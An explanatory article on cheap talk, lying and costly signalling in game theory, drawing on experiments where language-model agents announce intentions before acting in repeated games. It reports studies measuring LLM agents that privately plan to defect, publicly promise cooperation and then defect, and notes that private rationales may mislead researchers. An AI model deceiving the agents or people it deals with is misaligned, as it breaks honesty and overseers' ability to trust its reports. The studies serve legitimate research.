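# Public signals and private actions: how language models talk, act and deceive in repeated strategic games

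## Announcing, acting and remembering in a repeated game

In a repeated game with announcements, players declare what they intend to do, choose in private what they actually do, and then play again with some record of both. Economists use such games to study promises between business partners, and political scientists to study threats between states. In recent years, researchers have also had large language models play them to see whether the models do what they say they will.

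In game theory, a game is any situation in which the participants, called players, each receive a payoff that depends on what the others do. The payoff is a number that may stand for money, points or territory, and a player who follows the theory picks whatever makes it largest.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma, with and without talk

The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ana and Bo each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can see the other's choice before making their own. Game theorists call such moves simultaneous, even if Ana decides on Monday and Bo on Tuesday. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) used the payoffs below (Ana's first) with pairs of language models in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*.

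| | Bo cooperates | Bo defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Bo cooperates. Ana gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Suppose he defects: she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection pays better either way, which makes it a dominant strategy, one that beats the alternatives whatever the other player does. Bo faces the same numbers, so both defect and get 1 each, although 3 each was on offer. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. (From mutual cooperation either of them could switch and go from 3 to 5, so that combination does not hold.)

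Over ten rounds, each player earns 30 points if both always cooperate and 10 if both always defect. If Ana defects from the first round and Bo responds by defecting for the rest of the game, she earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. A player who expects retaliation may therefore have a reason to cooperate that they wouldn't have in a single round. The strength of that reason depends on how long the players expect to continue and what they learn about each other as they play.

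Next, add a step at the start of each round in which Ana and Bo send each other one sentence, such as "I will cooperate". Economists call this cheap talk when the message costs nothing, binds nobody and nobody can check it at the time. The table above still gives every payoff. There are four possible pairs of announcements and four pairs of actions, sixteen combinations in all, but only the actions count. If *m* stands for an announcement and *a* for an action, Ana's payoff *u* obeys

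*u*(*m*_Ana, *m*_Bo, *a*_Ana, *a*_Bo) = *u*(*a*_Ana, *a*_Bo).

A player gets 5 points for defecting on a cooperator whether she promised to cooperate, threatened to defect or said something unrelated, so defection remains dominant. Her announcement is cheap talk, which doesn't change the payoffs and can work only by changing what the other player believes. A commitment does change the payoffs. For example, she could lodge 3 points with a referee and forfeit them if she announces cooperation and then defects. After promising to cooperate, she would get 2 for defecting against a cooperator and −2 against a defector, while cooperating would still bring 3 and 0, so she would do better to keep her word.

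In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, even that should not help if Bo cares only about his points, because defecting is his best reply whatever he believes. Beliefs matter much more in a Stag Hunt. In the four-player version in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), everyone gets 10 points if all four players hunt stag. If even one hunts hare, the hare hunters get 3 each and the stag hunters get nothing. A player should therefore hunt stag if the chance that all three partners will do so is above 30 per cent, and hare if it is below. A false announcement of "stag" can raise a partner's estimate of that chance above 30 per cent, so that the partner hunts stag and misses the 3 points from hunting hare. The theory of cheap talk deals with when a rational player should believe such a message.

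### When the words arrive, and whether the deeds come out

Experiments that look similar differ in when players read each other's announcements. In Lorè and colleagues' program, the two models write their messages one after the other, but neither sees the other's message until both are written. Each model then chooses an action. In *When Agents Lie*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), five models announced in turn, so later speakers could read the earlier announcements, and all five made their final choices after the last announcement. In both designs, a false announcement reaches the other players in time to influence their actions in that round.

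In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), two models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and each produces a public signal and an action every turn. Each model commits to its action before seeing the rival's signal for that turn, which arrives on the next turn together with what the rival actually did. (One passage calls the signal a channel of communication within the turn, but Payne's detailed account of the sequence rules that out.) A false signal therefore cannot mislead the rival about the move it accompanies, because the rival sees both at once. It can only change the record from which the rival predicts later moves. The models' conditional statements of resolve are an exception, because a threat about what will follow if the rival crosses some line still gives the rival new information when it arrives a turn late.

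Some of the text a model writes is never shown to its rivals. Shi and colleagues collect a private plan from each model before it announces anything, and Payne collects a private rationale along with each action. Such text can perhaps deceive a researcher, but it can't deceive the other players.

Actions also vary in how private they are. In these experiments an action is private only at the moment of choice, and everyone sees it once the round is over. Keeping an action secret permanently is harder, because other players may be able to infer it from their scores. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, Bo can work out what Ana did from his own score. If he cooperated, a score of 3 means that she did too, and 0 means that she did not. With more players, the result may not reveal who did what. Shi and colleagues include a public goods game in which five players hold 5 tokens each and decide how many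 to pay into a common pool. They show every contribution afterwards. If they had shown only the total and everyone had promised 5, players would have known from a pool of 20 that somebody broke a promise, but not who.

Putting the timing of the message together with the fate of the action gives these cases:

| The rival reads the announcement | The action comes out after the round | The action never comes out |
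|---|---|---|
| **before acting** | A false announcement can mislead at once, and the record then exposes it | It can mislead at once, and nothing in the record exposes it |
| **only afterwards** | It cannot mislead about that action, only alter the record | It can mislead about what happened, and so affect later rounds |
| **never** | It misleads no player | It misleads no player |

A count of broken announcements therefore means different things in different experiments. If the rival reads an announcement before acting, a false one may be an attempt to win the current round. In Payne's experiment, a false announcement gains nothing on the turn it is made, so any advantage has to come later.

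### Lies, bluffs and changes of mind

Suppose Ana announced cooperation and then defected. The difference between what she said she would do and what she did is a signal-action gap. The term does not imply that she lied, and even if she did, she may not have deceived Bo.

In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020), the economist Joel Sobel defines a lie as a statement with an accepted meaning that the speaker believes to be false. An announced intention is a lie in this sense if the speaker does not hold it, as when Ana says "I will cooperate" after deciding to defect. The traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* also requires that the speaker intend the other person to believe the untruth. Sobel leaves the audience out of his definition so that he can ask separately how a lie affects them.

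Deception does concern the audience. It means causing, or trying to cause, a false belief in another player for one's own ends. Sobel makes the part about belief exact by comparing the message with others that the speaker could have sent. Say Ana is going to defect. If she admitted it, Bo would put the chance of defection at 90 per cent, and after "I will cooperate" he puts it at 30. A message *m* is deceptive, on Sobel's definition, if there is some other message *n* that leaves the truth at least possible in the hearer's mind and for which

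μ(· | *m*) = *p* μ(· | *n*) + (1 − *p*) ρ.

Here μ(· | *m*) is the hearer's belief after message *m*, ρ is a belief that gives the truth zero probability, and 0 ≤ *p* < 1. In the example *p* is one third, so Bo's belief after the false promise is a mixture of one third what he would have believed after the admission and two thirds ρ. The definition compares Bo's belief with what he would have believed after another message Ana could have sent, rather than with what he believed beforehand. If Bo ignores messages, his belief is the same after all of them, so Ana cannot deceive him however much she lies.

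Letters of recommendation can be an example of that last case. They overstate candidates' abilities, but if every employer expects this and discounts for it, the false letters deceive nobody. Sobel mentions "puffery" as a name for such lies. Deceiving someone with true statements is called "paltering". For example, Ana truthfully tells Bo, "I have cooperated in every round so far", so that he will expect cooperation in the round in which she has decided to defect.

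Sobel's formal model is about private facts, not plans. He connects the two through a game that the economist Vincent Crawford analysed, in which one player says "I am going to play UP" or "I am going to play DOWN" before a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss. When both players are fully rational, the statement carries no information about the coming move and the listener ignores it, so lies occur but deceive no one. Crawford then adds speakers who always tell the truth, speakers who always lie, and listeners who always believe the statement or always expect the opposite. The statement now carries information about what kind of speaker is talking, and a calculating speaker can gain from a listener who believes it.

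Bluffs and overshoots are possible only when actions can be ranked from weak to strong, as they can in a crisis. A government bluffs if it announces a blockade but sends only a protest note. It overshoots if it acts more harshly than it announced. (Sobel uses "bluff" more widely, for any deceptive move that a player would not make if the other side knew everything, such as a large bet on a poor hand at poker.) Neither term implies a particular motive, and the mismatch may be unintended. In Payne's simulation, a nuclear-level action has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of setting off an accident, which pushes the action one to three rungs up the escalation ladder. The side that suffers the accident learns that it was accidental, but its rival sees only the harsher action alongside a milder signal.

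Ana breaks a promise whenever she announces cooperation and then defects. If she meant to cooperate when she announced it, but switched after reading Bo's announcement, she changed her mind and did not lie. Shi and colleagues try to tell these cases apart by comparing each model's private plan, public announcement and final choice. When a model plans to defect, announces cooperation and defects, they call the deception premeditated. When it plans to cooperate, announces cooperation and then defects, they call the deviation impulsive. Comparing all three also reveals lies that don't end in a broken promise, where a player plans to defect, announces cooperation and then cooperates after all.

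### How a language model plays

A model agent is a language model that a researcher's program prompts to act as one of the players. The program sends the model a text with the rules and payoffs, reads an action from the reply, calculates the scores and starts the next round. Lorè and colleagues label the actions A and B, show the payoff table without the game's usual name, and report the earlier actions and payoffs at every round. The text also states the goal. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* gives the player the "sole objective" of maximizing its personal score, so the self-interest in that experiment comes from the researchers' instructions.

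A model's output is also partly random, because the software usually draws each word from a range of likely ones. The same prompt can lead to cooperation on one run and defection on the next. Researchers therefore run each experiment many times. Lorè and colleagues ran 100 separate pairs for each combination of model, game, cover story and presence or absence of messages.

Memory needs the most care because an agent in these set-ups remembers a betrayal only if the program writes it into a later prompt, and the researchers made different choices about what to write. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* includes all messages and actions from previous rounds. Shi and colleagues show each model the full outcome of a round once and ask it for a trust score from 1 to 5 and a sentence or two about each other player. Only those scores and assessments go into the prompt for the next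 round's plan. Payne lets the record fade with time, except for major betrayals, meaning cases where the rival went far beyond what it had announced. An overshoot can therefore stay in the record permanently, while an empty threat fades at the ordinary rate. This rule accounts for some of what looks like a model holding a grudge.

"Private reasoning" is also text the model generates, but the program does not show it to the rivals. Shi and colleagues obtain it by asking the model separately what it plans to do and what it will say in public, which hints that the two might differ. Their program then adds the plan to the prompts for the announcement and the final choice. The plan can therefore help produce the action it seems to predict, as a written instruction would, and this may explain some of the agreement between plan and action. Payne similarly feeds the output of each stage of a turn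 into the next. Shi and colleagues also warn that a plan may not reflect the computation behind the model's choice, so they describe the premeditation they measure as self-reported.

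## What theory says about a single exchange of words

Most of the theory of cheap talk follows from asking whether a speaker would say the same thing if it were false. If a player would say "I will cooperate" either way, the listener learns nothing from hearing it. The answer depends on how closely the two players' interests agree, and it has an exact form for talk about a private fact. Announced plans are harder to analyze because the speaker can still change a plan after the listener has believed it.

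### How much a biased speaker can convey

Suppose Ana runs a branch office and knows how much money it needs next year. Bo sets the budget at head office. He knows only that the need lies between zero and 1 million, with every amount equally likely. He wants the budget to match the need, and Ana wants somewhat more. Write *t* for the need and *a* for the budget, both in millions, and *b* for Ana's bias, which Bo knows. Their payoffs are

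Bo: −(*a* − *t*)²

Ana: −(*a* − *t* − *b*)²

so each loses the square of the distance from a favourite budget, which is *t* for Bo and *t* + *b* for Ana. This is a simple case of the model in Crawford and Sobel (1982), *Strategic Information Transmission*, where a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver whose action then settles the outcome for both.

Suppose the bias is 0.05, or 50,000. Bo can't simply accept Ana's figure, since an office that needed 400,000 would then ask for 450,000. Subtracting 50,000 doesn't help either, because she would add another 50,000 to make up for it. But talk need not fail, because a message can mean something without being precise, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk*. If Bo only ever responds with one of a few budgets, the next one up may be so far above what Ana wants that exaggerating would hurt her.

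Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium of their model has this shape. The sender in effect divides the range into intervals and reports only which one the truth falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

The size of the intervals follows from two requirements. Let one interval run from *x* to *y* and the next from *y* to *z*. When Bo hears which interval the need lies in, his best budget is its midpoint, because every amount inside is equally likely. And if the need is exactly *y*, Ana must be indifferent between the two messages. If she preferred the higher one, she would also send it for needs slightly below *y*, and the boundary would not hold. Her favourite budget, *y* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the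 two midpoints:

*y* + *b* = ½ [ (*x* + *y*)/2 + (*y* + *z*)/2 ]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

*z* − *y* = (*y* − *x*) + 4*b*

Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it, so claims of a small need are more precise than claims of a large one. This makes sense because Ana is tempted only to overstate her need.

The same rule limits how many intervals can fit. If the lowest has length *d* and there are *N* of them, the lengths add up to *Nd* + 4*b*(1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1)), or *Nd* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and this total must equal 1. Since *d* has to be positive,

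2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

For *b* = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 with three intervals and 1.2 with four, so Ana can use at most three. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, and each of the others is 0.2 longer than the one below it, so the cuts are at about 0.133 and 0.467.

| The office needs | Ana reports | Bo grants |
|---|---|---|
| up to 133,000 | "low" | 67,000 |
| 133,000 to 467,000 | "medium" | 300,000 |
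| above 467,000 | "high" | 733,000 |

An office that needs 100,000 would like to have 150,000. An honest "low" brings it 67,000, which is 83,000 less than it wants. "Medium" would bring 300,000, which is 150,000 more than it wants, so Ana reports "low". She never lies in this equilibrium, but the conflict of interest makes her reports vague. A researcher who counted only false statements would miss the conflict.

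Two less informative equilibria exist for the same bias. In one, Ana uses two messages, with the cut at 0.4, and in the other she conveys nothing. Bo's average squared error is about 0.083 if he learns nothing, 0.023 with two messages and 0.016 with three. Ana's average loss is higher than his by *b*², or 0.0025, in all three cases. So before Ana learns the need, both would choose the three-message equilibrium if they could agree on it.

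As the bias grows, the number of usable messages falls. Two intervals are possible only when *b* < 1/4, because at *b* = 1/4 the lower one shrinks to nothing. From that point on, the only equilibrium is one in which Bo ignores Ana's message and grants 500,000. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages don't depend on the truth and the listener's action doesn't depend on the messages. Ana and Bo both still want a larger budget for an office with a larger need, but a difference of 250,000 in the budgets they want is enough to make talk useless.

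### When the listener could believe but doesn't

Babbling is always an equilibrium, even between players with no conflict of interest. If the listener ignores the speaker, the speaker has no reason to say anything informative, and if the speaker says nothing informative, the listener has no reason to pay attention.

Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with Sally, who is applying for work at the Rayco Corporation. She knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks the two are equally likely. It can offer her a demanding job or an undemanding one.

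| Sally's payoff, then Rayco's | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| **High ability** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Low ability** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally and Rayco both want her to have the job that suits her ability, so she has no reason to lie. Saying "my ability is high" should be enough for Rayco to offer her the right job. But in another equilibrium, Rayco ignores what she says and always offers the undemanding job, because its average payoff from that job is 1.5, compared with 0.5 from the demanding one.

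Suppose one payoff changes, and low-ability Sally gets 2 instead of 0 from the demanding job, perhaps because it is better paid and nobody monitors performance closely. Sally will then claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

Rayco may ignore Sally in both versions, but Farrell and Rabin think this is a reasonable prediction only in the second. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. A message can fail because the listener disbelieves it, but in their view it should not fail because the listener pretends not to understand English.

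Farrell and Rabin also reject the idea that players will share as much information as their incentives allow. In their example, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If Rayco hires her for the right task, she gets 2 and Rayco gets 5. If it hires her for the wrong one, she gets 1 and Rayco loses 2. If it hires her as a manager who picks the task herself, both get 3. Full disclosure is an equilibrium, but only if Rayco interprets every possible remark, even "I won't tell you", as naming one of the tasks. If Rayco instead takes "I won't tell you" literally, its best choice is to make her a manager, because guessing the task would bring it only 1.5 on average, so Sally does better by not telling.

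### Announcing a plan

Ana could misreport her budget need but not change it. A speaker can change a plan, however, and being believed can give them a reason to carry it out or drop it. Farrell and Rabin give the example of Susan and Roberto, who are leaving the office in separate cars and want to eat together. The town has three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good restaurant and 1 if they meet at the station. If they miss each other, anyone who went to the station gets −2 and anyone who went to a good restaurant gets 0.

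Susan tells Roberto, "I'm off to Eatery 2." He can reason that she would want him to believe this if it were true, but not if she were going somewhere else, because a false belief would send him to the wrong place. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-signalling, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true.

Roberto can also reason that if Susan thinks he believes her, she will expect to find him at Eatery 2 and will want to go there herself. This makes her message self-committing, meaning that a speaker who expects it to be believed has a reason to carry it out. A message is self-committing when the announced action and the listener's best reply to it form a Nash equilibrium. Susan's message passes both tests, so she can name any good restaurant and expect Roberto to meet her there.

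The economist Thomas Schelling emphasised how people coordinate without talking. In his best-known example, people who had agreed to meet in New York but hadn't said where tended to pick Grand Central Station. Such an obvious choice is called a focal point. Farrell and Rabin think economists have overemphasised focal points, since people who need to coordinate can usually talk. If the station restaurant is the obvious meeting place in Susan's town, the pair get a payoff of 1 each if they say nothing and 3 each if one of them says a single sentence.

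In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, "I will cooperate" is neither self-signalling nor self-committing. It is not self-signalling because, with the payoffs used earlier, Ana gains from Bo's cooperation whether she plans to cooperate (3 instead of 0) or to defect (5 instead of 1), so she wants him to believe the message either way. It is not self-committing because, if Bo believes her and cooperates, she earns 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating.

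Experiments with language models often let both players announce at once, which can prevent even credible messages from helping them coordinate. Suppose Pat and Chris would rather spend the evening together than apart, but Pat prefers the opera and Chris a prize fight. If both go to the opera, Pat gets 2 and Chris gets 1. If both go to the fight, Pat gets 1 and Chris gets 2. If they go to different events, both get nothing. "I'm going to the opera" passes both tests when Pat says it, and so does "I'm going to the fight" when Chris says it. But if they say these things at the same time, they still have no shared plan. More rounds of talk help, although arguing over which plan to follow may use up part of the gain. Farrell and Rabin cite Rabin's result that, with enough rounds, each player can expect at least the payoff from the other's favourite equilibrium, because each can always give in.

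### Aumann's Stag Hunt

One game falls between the restaurants and the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an announcement in it passes one test and fails the other. The game theorist Robert Aumann proposed it in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between hunting stag and hunting rabbits.

| Artemis's payoff, then Calliope's | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
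|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose Artemis tells Calliope, "I plan to hunt stag." The message is self-committing because, if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by hunting stag too and only 8 by hunting rabbits. But Artemis would want Calliope to believe the message even if she planned to hunt rabbits, because she would then get 8 if Calliope hunted stag and 7 if they competed for rabbits.

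Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness, 1998, *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*), because Artemis would announce stag whether she planned to hunt stag or rabbits. Calliope also has a lot to lose. If *q* is the chance that Artemis hunts stag, Calliope expects 9*q* from stag and 8*q* + 7(1 − *q*) from rabbits, so stag is worth the risk only if *q* is above 7/8. If the announcement raised her estimate of *q* from 60 to 80 per cent, she would still do better to hunt rabbits.

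Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has force but suspect that talk would still do much to help the hunters coordinate on the stag. They stress that an announcement can change the speaker's incentives as well as reveal her plan, because it can change what she expects the listener to do. The payoffs partly support them. If Artemis is confident that Calliope will believe her, she expects to earn 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so she has no motive to lie. But Calliope has to worry that Artemis doubts her words will work, and so hunts rabbits to be safe while saying "stag" in case it earns her the extra point. Whether the announcement is credible thus depends on whether each player expects the other to find it credible, which the payoffs do not determine.

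Whether Artemis decides before or after she speaks may matter for the same reason. If she has already decided to hunt rabbits, her message can only be an attempt to raise her payoff from 7 to 8. If she decides after speaking, Calliope's belief can still affect what Artemis chooses.

Farrell and Rabin also point to invitations to collude, in which one of two competing firms proposes that both cut output. The proposal is not self-signalling, since a firm that didn't plan to cut its own output would still want its rival to cut. Antitrust law nevertheless discourages such conversations between competitors, and Farrell and Rabin think the experimental evidence supports the law. Evidence from experiments on the Stag Hunt itself is mixed, and *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* reports results that support Aumann. Aumann's logic is not in dispute, but it remains unsettled how far a self-committing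 message can influence people when it is not self-signalling.

Whether Aumann's argument applies depends on small differences in payoffs. In the four-player Stag Hunt described earlier, from *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, a hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do. A player who plans to hunt hare gains nothing by persuading anyone else to hunt stag, so Aumann's reason for distrusting the word "stag" is absent. If the models coordinated successfully in this game, we would learn little about whether talk can overcome that reason for distrust.

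### Lying to an opponent

In all these games the players have something to gain together. Opposing generals usually do not, and they go to great trouble to mislead each other even though, as noted earlier, fully rational opponents would ignore announcements. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, starts from the Allies' decision to feint at Calais and attack Normandy on D-Day. His formal game is the "UP" or "DOWN" contest mentioned earlier, with "up" standing for an attack on Calais, where an unexpected landing would be worth more. With a value of 1.4 for Calais against 1 for Normandy, one of the cases he works out, the payoffs are:

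| Attacker's payoff, then defender's | Defend Normandy | Defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack Calais** | 1.4, −1.4 | 0, 0 |
| **Attack Normandy** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

If the defender tended to believe announcements, the attacker would name one place and land at the other. A defender who expected this would guard the place that was not named, and the attacker would then start telling the truth. The attacker can exploit any tendency to believe or disbelieve the announcement, so the defender ignores it and both sides randomise. The attacker goes to Calais with probability 1/(1 + 1.4), about 42 per cent, and to Normandy otherwise. The defender guards Normandy 42 per cent of the time. The attacker's expected payoff is about 0.58 with or without the announcement.

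Crawford solves this problem by adding the simpler players described earlier. In a 2001 presentation of the model, he calls the simpler defenders believers if they guard the place the attacker names, and inverters if they guard the other one. The simpler attackers, truth-tellers and liars, all attack Calais because they expect the defender to be in the wrong place. The truth-tellers therefore announce "Calais" and the liars "Normandy". The remaining players on each side choose by calculation, knowing how common each kind of opponent is but not which kind they face.

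The following mix, made up for illustration, satisfies his conditions. Of every ten defenders, five are believers, two are inverters and three calculate. Of every ten attackers, two tell the truth, six lie and two calculate. A calculating attacker has two promising options:

- Announce "Normandy" and attack Calais. This catches the five believers, for an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7.
- Announce "Calais" and attack Normandy. This catches the five believers and also the three calculating defenders, who are guarding Calais, for 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

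The second option is the D-Day plan, and it beats the 0.58 available when everyone is fully rational. It seems odd that this plan works against a calculating defender. If he hears "Normandy", he knows that the speaker is a liar bound for Calais. If he hears "Calais", the speaker is equally likely to be a truth-teller, who will attack there, or a calculating attacker, who will land at Normandy. Either choice of where to guard will then be wrong half the time. He loses 1.4 if he wrongly guards Normandy and 1 if he wrongly guards Calais, so he guards Calais, knowing that the attack may come at Normandy.

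Most of this comes from the believers' losses. Against this mix of attackers, a believer loses 1.04 on average, compared with 0.28 for an inverter and 0.20 for a defender who calculates. A language model that took announcements at face value would be in the believer's position.

The best lie depends on how many people will fall for it. If six defenders in ten were believers and two were inverters, the attacker would do better to announce Normandy and land at Calais, for 0.84 against 0.80. And if calculating players are common enough on both sides, the advantage disappears. Their randomising cancels out whatever anyone could gain by fooling the simpler players, and every type gets the same expected payoff as in the fully rational game. Lying pays in this model when there are enough believers, or few enough rival calculators, for the lie to escape being cancelled out. (Crawford also mentions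 Sobel's 1985 account of an enemy who poses as a friend over repeated meetings, which needs no such simple players.)

### Signals that cost something

A listener can still believe a speaker who has a good reason to lie if the signal would be too hard for a liar to send. In the economist Michael Spence's standard example, a capable worker gets an education to show an employer her ability. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the general theory.

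Suppose an able worker is worth 50,000 to an employer and a less able one 30,000. The employer can see how many years a worker has studied but not how able she is. Each year of study costs the able worker 5,000 in money and effort, and the less able worker 10,000 because she finds it harder. Assume that studying teaches nothing useful. The employer pays 50,000 to anyone with at least *y* years of study and 30,000 to everyone else.

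The less able worker stays away from college if 50,000 − 10,000*y* is no more than 30,000, so *y* must be at least 2. The able worker enrols if 50,000 − 5,000*y* is at least 30,000, so *y* can be at most 4. Any requirement from two to four years therefore sorts the workers correctly, and the employer's belief that graduates are able is right. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium. In a pooling equilibrium, both kinds of worker send the same signal, so the employer learns nothing from it.

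In general, a signal separates two types when it costs the strong type less than that type gains from being recognised, and costs the weak type more than it would gain from passing for strong. The two costs must therefore differ. If a year of study cost both workers 5,000, the less able worker would accept any requirement that the able one would, and the degree would not distinguish them however expensive it was. Sobel states the requirement for any number of types as the single-crossing condition, under which, if a lower type is indifferent between two combinations of signal and response, a higher type strictly prefers the one with the higher signal. He then builds a separating equilibrium from the bottom up. The lowest type chooses as it would if everyone knew its type, and each higher type chooses the best signal that the type below would not want to copy.

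Proving ability through study is wasteful. With a two-year requirement, the able worker ends up with 40,000, although she would have 50,000 if the employer could see her ability. She may even be worse off than if nobody studied. If two thirds of applicants are able, an employer who cannot tell them apart would then pay everyone the average of about 43,300. Nobody studying is also an equilibrium, provided the employer would treat an unexpected degree as no evidence of ability.

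*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers cases between free words and expensive degrees. The speaker can misreport a private fact, but lying itself has a downside, perhaps guilt or the risk of a penalty.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling turned away from contests like the one at Calais. He argued that nearly all dealings between people mix conflict with common interest, according to the Nobel Prize (2005) background paper on his work. For example, when a government threatens war over a distant ally, both sides may prefer to avoid the war, so the other side may doubt that the government would carry out its threat. Schelling's answer, according to Reiter (2025) in *Introduction: Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, was that states can make such commitments more believable by tying their own hands. A state that removes the option of backing down, or makes backing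 down harmful enough to itself, no longer needs the other side to trust its character. Ana's deposit with the referee in the Prisoner's Dilemma worked this way by making "I will cooperate" a self-committing message.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) compares this method with Spence's by distinguishing between leaders who tie their hands and leaders who sink costs. A leader sinks costs by spending money at the outset, for instance on mobilising troops. The money is gone whatever happens next, so it doesn't change whether fighting is better than giving way. A leader who ties her hands spends nothing at the outset but creates a penalty, usually punishment by voters at home, that she suffers only if the rival challenges and she backs down. Political scientists call such penalties audience costs.

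Both of Fearon's games have the same order of moves. A defender chooses how large a signal to send, a challenger sees it and decides whether to challenge, and the defender then decides whether to fight. In an invented example that illustrates the two signals, a territory is worth 30 to a resolved defender and 10 to an unresolved one. War lowers either defender's payoff by 8 and gives an even chance of keeping the territory. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 30 − 8 = 7 to the resolved defender and 0.5 × 10 − 8 = −3 to the unresolved one, who would rather give way and get 0. The example also assumes that the challenger always challenges a defender it believes to be unresolved and holds back if it expects a fight.

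Sunk costs work like the degree. The unresolved defender will spend at most 10 to keep territory worth 10 to it, while the resolved one will spend up to 23, the difference in value between keeping the territory in peace and fighting for it. If the resolved defender spends 12, the rival can tell the two apart.

Now suppose either defender can publicly vow to fight, with a penalty of 5 for breaking the vow. If the unresolved defender makes the vow and is challenged, she gets −3 for fighting and −5 for backing down, so she fights. The rival has reason to take the vow seriously from either defender, so it deters a challenge without revealing whether the defender was resolved to begin with.

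Suppose that one rival in ten challenges even when it expects a fight. The resolved defender who makes the vow gets 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 7 = 27.7 on average. If she spends 12 on mobilisation instead, she gets 15.7. The unresolved defender also gains from the vow, averaging 8.7 instead of nothing, but one time in ten she fights a war she would otherwise have avoided by giving way. In Fearon's model, too, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though the ability to do so creates a greater risk of war than sunk costs do.

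Real signals seldom fit only one of Fearon's two types. Mobilising troops costs money, but it also improves the chance of winning and so makes fighting more attractive. Fearon's types combine when the sender incurs a cost with whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, separates the two, which gives four kinds of cost.

| | The sender pays in any case | The cost depends on what the sender does later |
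|---|---|---|
| **Paid when signalling** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs, which the sender recovers by carrying out the threat |
| **Paid later** | Installment costs | Tied-hands costs, which fall on a sender who backs down |

A nuclear base on an ally's soil involves both a sunk cost and installment costs. The government pays to build the base and commits to paying to run it, which Quek puts at roughly 260 million dollars a year for a base in Europe. The construction money is already spent, but the rival has to judge whether the government will keep paying the installments.

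Fearon's other main result is that leaders in his model never bluff in equilibrium, meaning that they never create or incur a cost and then fail to respond to a challenge. The numbers above suggest why. If a mobilisation that cost 5 were enough to deter a rival, the unresolved defender would mobilise too. A rival who knew this and thought most defenders were unresolved would challenge anyway, and the 5 would be wasted. If the unresolved defender instead made a public vow with a penalty of 2 for breaking it, she would still prefer to back down, so the rival could discount the vow in the same way. With a penalty above 3 she would fight, so the vow would not be a bluff. Fearon also treats the result as a puzzle, because the same reasoning does not seem to prevent all bluffs in actual crises.

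## What theory says when players meet again and remember

In Fearon's account, leaders need the risk of angering voters or the expense of mobilising to make a threat believable. When the same players meet repeatedly, their record from earlier rounds can make threats and promises believable instead. A player who breaks a promise today may find that nobody believes her next time, and she can lose more from that than she gained by breaking it.

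### The price of a broken promise

Suppose Ana and Bo play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. There is no fixed last round. They promise each other that they will cooperate, and both do so until one of them defects, after which both defect forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy.

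Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one point in the next round. A δ of 0.9 can mean that Ana is slightly impatient, or that the game has a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round. If she keeps her promise, she expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

and if she breaks it now, she expects

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. If δ is the chance of another round, the game needs to last only two rounds on average for this to hold. At δ = 0.9, Ana gains 2 points today by breaking the promise but loses 2 points in every later round, and those later losses are worth 18 points today.

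The threat behind this is credible because neither player has to act against their own interest to carry out the punishment. Once each expects the other to defect, defecting is the best reply.

Ana's words are still cheap talk, and they affect her payoff only because Bo uses the record to decide what to do next. The promise isn't necessary in this simple case, since two players who never spoke could follow the same rule about actions. Announcements matter more when a player sometimes has a good reason not to cooperate that the others cannot see.

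### The folk theorem

Grim trigger is one of a great many equilibria. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it informally before anyone published it, describes how many. It uses each player's minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, because Ana can always get at least that much by defecting.

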